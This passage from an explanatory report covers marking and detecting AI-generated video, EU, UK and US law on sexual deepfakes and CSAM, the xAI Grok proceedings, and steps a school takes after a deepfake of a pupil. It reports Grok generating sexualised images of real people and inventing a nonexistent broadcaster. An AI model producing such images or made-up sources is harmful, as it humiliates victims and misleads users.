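Some of the failures come from companies using different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. These platforms can evidently act on a mark in a form they expect. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta images that Instagram recognised. Meta marks its images with a simpler metadata tag, and Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee.

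Some platforms are starting to rely less on uploaders to label AI-generated videos. YouTube announced in 2026 that it would label these videos automatically even if the uploader doesn't disclose them, and that a label wouldn't affect recommendations or earnings, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was also testing automatic labels in November. The audits probably overstate how well the platforms perform, because the testers used well-known tools that mostly mark their output, while somebody who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that doesn't.

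### Why detection is different

Detection software estimates whether the statistical patterns in a clip's picture and sound better fit a camera recording or a generator. It can therefore be used on unmarked clips, but it can also mistake real footage for generated video. Gazis and colleagues regard poor performance on unfamiliar generators as the field's central unsolved problem. Compression on social platforms worsens performance further by changing the patterns the software relies on.

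Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose 2% of the clips on a platform are generated, and a detector flags 95% of them but also 5% of the real clips. Out of 10,000 clips, 200 are generated, and the detector flags 190 of those. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 real ones. Only 190 of the 680 flagged clips, about 28%, are generated.

If p is the share of clips that are generated, d the share of generated clips that the detector flags, and f the share of real clips that it flags, then the share of flagged clips that are generated is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). On this platform, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for nine out of ten flagged clips to be generated. A moderator can use the detector to decide which clips to examine first, but a school shouldn't clear or punish a pupil on its result.

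This problem is more serious in a police unit. AI accounted for about 5% of the criminal videos that the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2025. If investigators ran this detector on 1,000 such videos, it would flag about 48 of the 50 generated ones and about 48 of the other 950. About half of the flagged videos would therefore be recordings of real abuse, and an investigator who set them all aside as generated could miss a child who needed rescue.

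Asking a chatbot is a worse option for parents and teachers who want to check a video. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a NewsGuard test using Sora clips. Even with the watermark intact, ChatGPT failed to identify 7.5% of the clips as AI-generated and Grok failed on 30%, while Gemini identified them all. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. ChatGPT said it couldn't detect AI-generated videos in only 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

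### What a mark does for a child

Marks help a child most when the harm comes from people believing the video is real. If a developer finds its watermark in the video of the boy who appears to shout abuse at a teacher, the boy has strong evidence that AI made or altered it, and he no longer depends on an adult taking his word. Camera footage is very unlikely to contain a developer's watermark by chance, so a match should be much more reliable than an AI detector's estimate.

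Failing to find a mark, however, does not make the boy any more likely to be guilty. The clip may be real, or it may have lost its marks on the way to the school, or come from a tool that never added any. Even well-known tools vary in the marks they add. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) checked its test videos before they were uploaded to social platforms and found that one from Gemini had a visible watermark, signed metadata and SynthID, while one from Grok had metadata but no visible watermark or SynthID.

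Marking genuine footage as well could make a missing mark informative. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued for "fingerprinting real media" instead of chasing fakes, and some cameras already sign their pictures. But *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people could treat unmarked footage as suspect only if almost everything carried a mark and almost every platform preserved it. Until then, doing so would hurt children who have real evidence. For example, a school might dismiss a pupil's video of an assault because the old phone she used didn't sign it.

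Marks could also help police decide whether to search for a child. A reliable mark on an abuse video would show that AI had been involved, and a developer's record might lead police to whoever made it. But they couldn't conclude from the mark that no child was in danger. Offenders sometimes put existing abuse files through an AI tool, and the output could carry an accurate AI mark and still show a real child being abused. Even if AI invented the whole scene, the child's face may belong to somebody the offender sees every day. Police should still investigate marked videos and use the mark to decide what to investigate next.

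Marking a sexual deepfake as AI-generated does almost nothing for a girl whose classmates have seen her in it, because the clip can humiliate her even if they all know it is fake. A label might convince her parents that it isn't real, but she needs people to delete the clip and stop sharing it, so platforms don't protect her if they label it instead of removing it.

### What provenance data can give away

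Signed metadata can record who made a file, when and where. This is valuable for a news photograph, but if a mother photographs her daughter at their front door, it could give strangers the family's name, their address and the time the girl leaves for school. A clip generated from the picture doesn't have to include these details, because viewers only need to know that AI made it.

When platforms strip metadata from uploads, they remove evidence that AI made a clip, but they may also protect a family from being found. It would be better to delete the location and keep the record that AI made the clip. The EU's code of practice for AI companies would make this easier. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the code encourages companies that sign it to leave privacy-sensitive details out of any additional metadata. If a user asks to include them, the company should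 preferably store them separately from the AI mark. The code doesn't govern a mother's camera, so she still has to check what it records.

Visible marks can also expose children who make videos. Sora put the creator's username on many clips, so if someone reposted a fourteen-year-old's joke video, people on platforms she had never joined could see her username. Identifying the creator helps to hold bullies responsible, but OpenAI could keep the name in its own records instead of showing it to everyone.

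A father who deletes the clip of his waving baby may reasonably expect the company to delete its record of the clip too. But if it did, a bully could erase the evidence that he had made a clip by deleting it. The company could keep only the fingerprint and the account number, for a fixed period, and search them only when a victim or the police report a clip. This would be far less intrusive than keeping the baby's video.

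### Article 50 and its code of practice

Companies have commercial reasons not to mark their output. *AI Watermarking* cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes marking compulsory. It sets separate duties for providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them under their own authority.

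A provider must mark generated video in a form that software can read and must offer a way to detect the mark. The method has to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible. Ordinary editing is exempt. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give brightening a picture and blurring a face as examples. Making the girl in the portrait speak goes beyond ordinary editing, so the provider would have to mark that video.

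A deployer must tell people when a video is a deepfake. People must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools, so hidden metadata isn't enough. If the school were in Lyon, it would have to label its welcome clip, and a notice only at the start might not be enough if visitors arrived halfway through. If the intended audience includes children, the notice must be simple enough for them to understand. According to the Commission, a clip can also count as a deepfake because children in its foreseeable audience would believe it, even if adults wouldn't.

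A deepfake under the Act must resemble "existing" people, but in its guidelines the Commission reads this to include anyone who could plausibly exist, so the generated boy in the cereal advertisement would usually need a label. If the cereal company only commissioned the advertisement and left decisions about AI to its agency, the agency would be responsible for the label. Films and satire can use a less obtrusive notice. The history teacher's clip of a Victorian mill would probably need the standard label, because the Commission applies the standard rule to works that are both creative and informative.

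The largest gap for children is that the labelling duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of such use include deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and share on social media. A boy who posts a deepfake of a classmate therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it, though other laws may apply. The provider still has to mark the file, but platforms don't have to keep the mark, because under the Act they are neither providers nor deployers of a clip that somebody else made. The Commission only "strongly" encourages them to preserve it.

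Open-weight models leave another gap. Article 50 covers complete AI systems, even free and open-source ones, but not a model published only as a component for others to build on. The Commission encourages developers of such models to include marking. If they don't, whoever turns the model into a system and supplies it must add the marking. An offender who assembles a system at home is unlikely to do so.

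The code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but companies that choose another method must show that it is adequate. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026).

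Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements, so the code asks for several. Providers that sign the code agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, while keeping a record of outputs is optional. Providers that sign must also preserve, as far as feasible, existing metadata marks on material that users feed into their systems, forbid users to remove marks deliberately, and offer free detection. The code requires the detectors to work together by 2 February 2027. For now, someone with a suspicious clip may have to try one company's detector after another.

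Many companies weren't ready when the rules took effect. In August 2026, Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers, including some that generate only audio. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no public detector of their own. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator. Some of these companies still had time to comply under EU law, but a Californian law that took effect on the same day already required large providers to offer a detector.

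Public detectors are also unsuitable for sexual deepfakes of pupils, the images that worry schools most. A teacher who uploaded one to several detection websites would be spreading it, and should report it to the police or a hotline instead. The Commission's guidelines favour detectors that can run on the user's own device, which would let investigators check such material without sending it to anyone.

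Systems already on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection rules. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period ended on the day the Act's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes and CSAM took effect. A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

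Nobody has to retroactively mark footage made before 2 August 2026. If someone animated a girl's portrait in July 2026, the clip could lawfully circulate unmarked for the rest of her childhood.

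## Legal duties of makers, suppliers and platforms

If a girl finds sexual footage of herself online, she depends on laws that give separate duties to the person who made or shared it, the company that supplied the software and the platform that hosts it. Marking a video as AI-generated doesn't oblige anyone to take it down.

Each duty has its own weakness. Criminal law works only if the police can find the culprit. A ban on supplying the software can prevent harm, but it doesn't remove models that people have already downloaded. A duty to remove footage works even if nobody knows who made it, but only after somebody has seen it.

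| | Making and sharing | Supplying the software | Removing the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National criminal laws, with minimum standards from a 2011 directive | AI Act bans, since 2 December 2026 | Platforms must act promptly once notified, with no fixed deadline |
| UK | Crimes of making, sharing or possessing indecent images of children, including realistic generated ones | A new offence for tools made or adapted to produce CSAM | 48 hours for intimate images shared without consent |
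| US | Federal CSAM and obscenity laws, plus the Take It Down Act for publishing | Nothing in the Take It Down Act | 48 hours after a valid request |

### The two EU bans

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU forbids outright.

Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It protects people of any age. Point (bb) bans systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material (CSAM), regardless of consent. It uses the 2011 directive's definition of CSAM, which also covers realistic depictions of fictional children.

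The bans also differ in how they treat existing footage. A system doesn't breach point (ba) by brightening an intimate picture or changing its background, provided it exposes no more of the body and doesn't alter the sexual activity. Point (bb) has no such exception for CSAM, so read literally it can cover a system that only reworks an old abuse file. This kind of misuse is common in the American hotline's reports.

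Both bans apply to using a system as well as supplying one, but a deployer breaks them only by using it for the purpose of making prohibited material, not by producing such material accidentally. The AI Act's exclusion for purely personal use also applies, so the ban may not cover a boy who nudifies a classmate's picture at home. Prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law in his case. The AI Act is more useful against the company whose service he used.

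### The test for suppliers

A provider breaks the bans if its system is intended to produce the material. Even without that purpose, it breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

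A purpose-built nudification service is the easiest case because it advertises its purpose. It could operate lawfully only if the people depicted had agreed to appear in the pictures. The regulation's recitals, which explain the articles, call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, and a box ticked by the uploader isn't enough. The service would also have to exclude pictures of children altogether.

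A general video service has an innocent purpose, but its owner can foresee that someone will upload a classmate's portrait and ask for a sexual video. A single such clip that nobody can reproduce probably wouldn't breach the ban. If users could get such clips in a dozen attempts, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and letting people report misuse. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban covers only the part of a general system that produces the prohibited content, so the company could keep the rest running.

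Grok's behaviour in the winter of 2025–26 drew more attention to the problem than any nudification app had, according to Koever. Yet the new law probably wouldn't cover many of Grok's pictures. Its recitals exclude realistic, partly nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, and many of the pictures put people in swimwear or underwear. A sexualised picture of a child that falls under this exclusion doesn't breach point (ba), and breaches point (bb) only if it meets the directive's definition of CSAM.

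The test is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Article 5, like Article 50, applies to complete AI systems, not to weights published as a component. A developer can also argue that its model produces prohibited material only after significant technical modification, such as further training. But offenders don't have to do the training themselves if they can download a version that somebody else has adapted.

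Koever explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is treated as having made a new system and is therefore responsible for it. This is fair to the original developer, but it often leaves the authorities looking for someone anonymous. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" sites that direct visitors to nudification tools. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, has warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this would hamper research and leave the market to a few large companies.

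The law could address both concerns by requiring developers to take the precautions available to them before they publish a model. They can filter sexual material out of the training data and test what the model produces after further training. None of the developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined had reported such a test, so most would struggle to show that their safeguards were adequate.

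### How good is "adequate"?

The obvious criticism of the test is that "adequate" is vague. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing it. If users of a service make a million attempts in a year and its filters stop 99% of them, 10,000 attempts still succeed. The company's lawyers would call this a sufficient reduction, but a victim's lawyers would say that it isn't reliable prevention.

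Tying the standard to the state of the art makes it stricter as safeguards improve, but if the whole industry has weak safeguards, a weak safeguard may meet the standard. A fixed failure rate would be easier to enforce, but it would soon be out of date, and companies would have little reason to do better than it required.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans began to apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore had to comply before they knew how the Commission would finally interpret the law. The final guidelines may not settle the law's meaning either. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices as non-binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

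### The first day of the bans

Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main response to the law seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down.

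The researchers also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a fictional person, to avoid using anyone's photograph without consent. No site rejected the picture because of what it showed. This is strong evidence that the sites don't check much, but it can't prove a breach of point (ba), which protects only identifiable people. The Austrian Greens went further and said that none of the sites had effective safeguards. Mantzarlis reports more cautiously that it isn't clear whether the sites can prevent abuse, and suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with donated real pictures.

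NewsIreland.EU reports that Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. Anyone in Germany or Italy could have checked the main finding, so this is no reason to doubt it. But one day is too short to judge whether a ban works. The evidence about the authorities that have to enforce it is more worrying.

Most of the work falls to national authorities. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act, according to Koever. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban. Austria still hadn't named an authority, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

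The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. It would therefore be responsible for a chatbot on a large social network, while national authorities would handle a small nudification site that runs on another company's model. A deepfake can spread through a school in an afternoon, but if a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

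Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, which is enough to matter to an ordinary company. The owners of an anonymous site with no office in the EU may ignore a fine, but the companies that help people find and pay for these sites are easier to reach. On the first day, the European Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta, asking how they stop nudification apps from spreading. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court, so a girl's parents don't have to wait for a regulator to notice the service.

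### European criminal law and lawful testing

A 2011 directive requires EU countries to punish people who produce, share or possess CSAM, with a maximum sentence of at least three years for production. It was written before anyone could make realistic video from a portrait. The Commission proposed a replacement in February 2024. In June 2025 the European Parliament adopted a position that would also make it a crime to use, possess or distribute AI systems designed mainly for child sexual abuse.

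The bans that took effect in December 2026 still use the 2011 directive's definition of CSAM. The directive lets EU countries exempt realistic material that someone makes and keeps for private use. Child-protection groups want the EU to remove that exemption. Until it does, an EU country can ban a company from supplying a system without punishing a person who uses it privately.

The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool made or adapted for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. British governments usually bring such acts into force in stages. The offence can apply to a file on someone's computer as well as to a website, so police could act against a person who holds an adapted model even if they find no pictures. Prosecutors would still have to show what the tool was made or adapted for, which is easy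 for a model trained to reproduce a known victim but harder for a nudification service whose owner says it is for adults. In December 2025 the government promised to ban nudification tools as well.

A strict law on CSAM can also prevent developers from finding out whether their models produce it, because a tester who generates even one illegal picture commits an offence. The British act therefore lets ministers authorise testing by AI developers and child-protection organisations. This could give much better evidence than tests using the harmless stand-ins that researchers have had to rely on.

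The EU regulation also mentions testing but relies on national law. Testers may use a system to check whether it complies with the ban if their country recognises a defence for people who handle CSAM with lawful authority. A company that tests in two EU countries may therefore need two legal opinions. A common European authorisation would be safer for testers and would make it harder for a company to claim that the law prevented it from testing.

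### The US Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both genuine images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic picture.

The law is stricter when the victim is a child. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the child refused consent, but they must prove that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with two when the victim is an adult. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, which matters in sextortion cases where the offender has only a generated picture. For more explicit material, prosecutors can use the older CSAM laws, which carry much heavier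 sentences.

The offence doesn't cover making a picture and keeping it. It also doesn't cover fictional children, so it avoids most of the constitutional difficulty that the Supreme Court found in *Ashcroft*.

In April 2026 a man in Ohio became the first person convicted under the act. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The act let prosecutors charge him directly for publishing the forgeries, but it is hard to tell how much it added, because they could have brought a serious case on the other charges alone.

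Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim or a representative must sign the request, say where the image is, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

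Civil-liberties groups object mainly to the removal rules. Someone who falsely reports a lawful picture doesn't face the penalties that copyright law provides for false claims, and the person who posted it has no right under the act to have it restored. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is protected from liability, but one that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a penalty, so a small forum with no lawyers will probably delete whatever anyone complains about. Critics also fear that the government could enforce the act selectively, and that concern grew when Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

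These objections are weakest when the picture shows a naked child, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to keep it online. They are stronger for adult nudity in news reports, art and consensual pornography. Congress could reduce wrongful removals by punishing knowingly false requests and letting people appeal after a removal. A platform could still take down a suspected picture of a child immediately, then restore it if the removal was a mistake.

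### Proceedings against xAI

The Grok episode involved the duties of makers, suppliers and platforms, because users asked for the pictures, xAI supplied the software, and X published the results. The authorities had to rely on laws mostly written before this arrangement existed.

In January 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate whether the separate Grok service had created illegal images, because the act didn't cover every kind of chatbot. The act could therefore apply to a picture that Grok posted on X, but not to the same picture if a user made it privately in the Grok app.

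Later that month, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. California's attorney general began investigating xAI and demanded that it stop producing and distributing the material. In February, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of a wider criminal investigation.

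In March 2026, a court in Amsterdam acted faster than the regulators and ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing non-consensual nude images of people in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. A Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse had brought the case. xAI argued that it had already introduced safeguards, but the organisation had shown shortly before the hearing that they could fail. The court found the safeguards inadequate without relying on a general definition of "adequate".

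Three teenagers from Tennessee also sued xAI in a California federal court in March, alleging that someone had used its technology to turn real photographs of them into sexual images. One legal question in such cases is whether xAI can rely on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The company's claim to that protection is weaker than it would be if users had uploaded finished pictures, because Grok generated the images itself.

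### From discovery to removal

Suppose a fourteen-year-old in Leeds hears that a sexual deepfake of her, made from her school portrait, is in a class group chat. A friend offers to forward the clip so she can prove it exists.

The friend shouldn't forward the clip, because that spreads it further and is an offence, although police are very unlikely to pursue a child who was trying to help. The friend should instead write down the name of the chat, the account that posted the clip, the time, and any web address. The girl then tells an adult, ideally the school's safeguarding lead, a senior staff member whom every school in England must appoint.

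Government guidance tells staff not to copy, save or share such images, and not to look at them unless they can't avoid it. A teacher who asks to see the clip subjects the girl to another viewing and may create another copy. Staff can confiscate a phone and leave it for the police to examine. In this case they should contact the police promptly, because someone made the clip without the girl's consent and shared it to humiliate her. The company that generated the clip may have records that identify the account, but it may not keep them for long.

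Meanwhile, the girl or her parents should report the clip to every platform where it has appeared. She can also use Report Remove to have copies blocked, or report a web address to the Internet Watch Foundation if she doesn't have the file. She shouldn't ask her classmates for a copy to report.

According to Shultz and colleagues, British platforms now face the same 48-hour limit as American ones for removing reported intimate images. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. EU law requires platforms to act promptly after a report but sets no fixed deadline. Even 48 hours is a long time at school, since a clip that a pupil reports at lunchtime on Monday may lawfully stay up until Wednesday.

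Hash matching won't help much with the original group chat if the service uses end-to-end encryption, because the company can't see the files. The school has to contact the pupils in the group and their parents, and ask them to delete the clip once the police have what they need. If the boy uploads a new version the next week, the girl will probably have to report it again.

Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for relying on victims to find and report the material. Their study looked for sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, who have staff to help them. A fourteen-year-old without that help has to find and report the material around her schoolwork, so her school should offer to handle the reports and tell her only what she wants to know.

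The school must also decide what to do about the boy. The age of criminal responsibility in England is ten, so the police can treat him as a suspect. They can also record the offence and decide that formal action isn't in the public interest, although the record may still appear in some later background checks. The school can protect the girl before the police decide. If one of them has to change classes, it should be the boy. The pupils who forwarded the clip also need to understand that they took part in the abuse.

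Finally, the school should review its website. If the boy copied her portrait from there, other pupils' portraits are just as easy to copy. A photograph of the whole class from a distance would serve visitors almost as well as individual portraits.

### Footage that these laws don't cover

A girl might lose her friends and her place at school over a deepfake that shows her shouting racist abuse, but she would have far fewer rights than if the deepfake were sexual. Neither of the EU's new bans would apply, because the clip shows no nudity or sexual activity. The Take It Down Act wouldn't require anyone to remove it, and Report Remove wouldn't accept it.

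Older laws may help in some cases. In England it is an offence to knowingly send a false message intending to cause serious distress, so a boy who made the clip to ruin her life could be prosecuted, but probably not if he meant it as a joke. Her family could sue for defamation, but this is expensive and far too slow to stop a rumour. She could use data-protection law or, in a few countries, a likeness law to demand removal, but none of these options is as simple as a 48-hour deadline.

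Sexualised footage that isn't explicit is another gap in the law. The TikTok videos that Maldita reported show fictional girls who aren't identifiable, so neither point (ba) nor the Take It Down Act applies. Some of the clips might count as "indecent" in Britain, where the legal standard covers more than nudity. Elsewhere, removal may depend entirely on the platform's own rules.

On the day the EU bans began to apply, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) asked what further action Britain should take against emerging forms of degrading online behaviour, particularly towards women and girls. Extending the 48-hour rule to every false or unkind clip would be a mistake, because platforms would delete satire and genuine evidence of misconduct along with the fakes. A narrower rule could cover realistic deepfakes of identifiable children that falsely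 show them committing a crime or abusing someone. The platform could stop recommending the clip as soon as the child reported it, then give the person who posted it a short time to show it was real.
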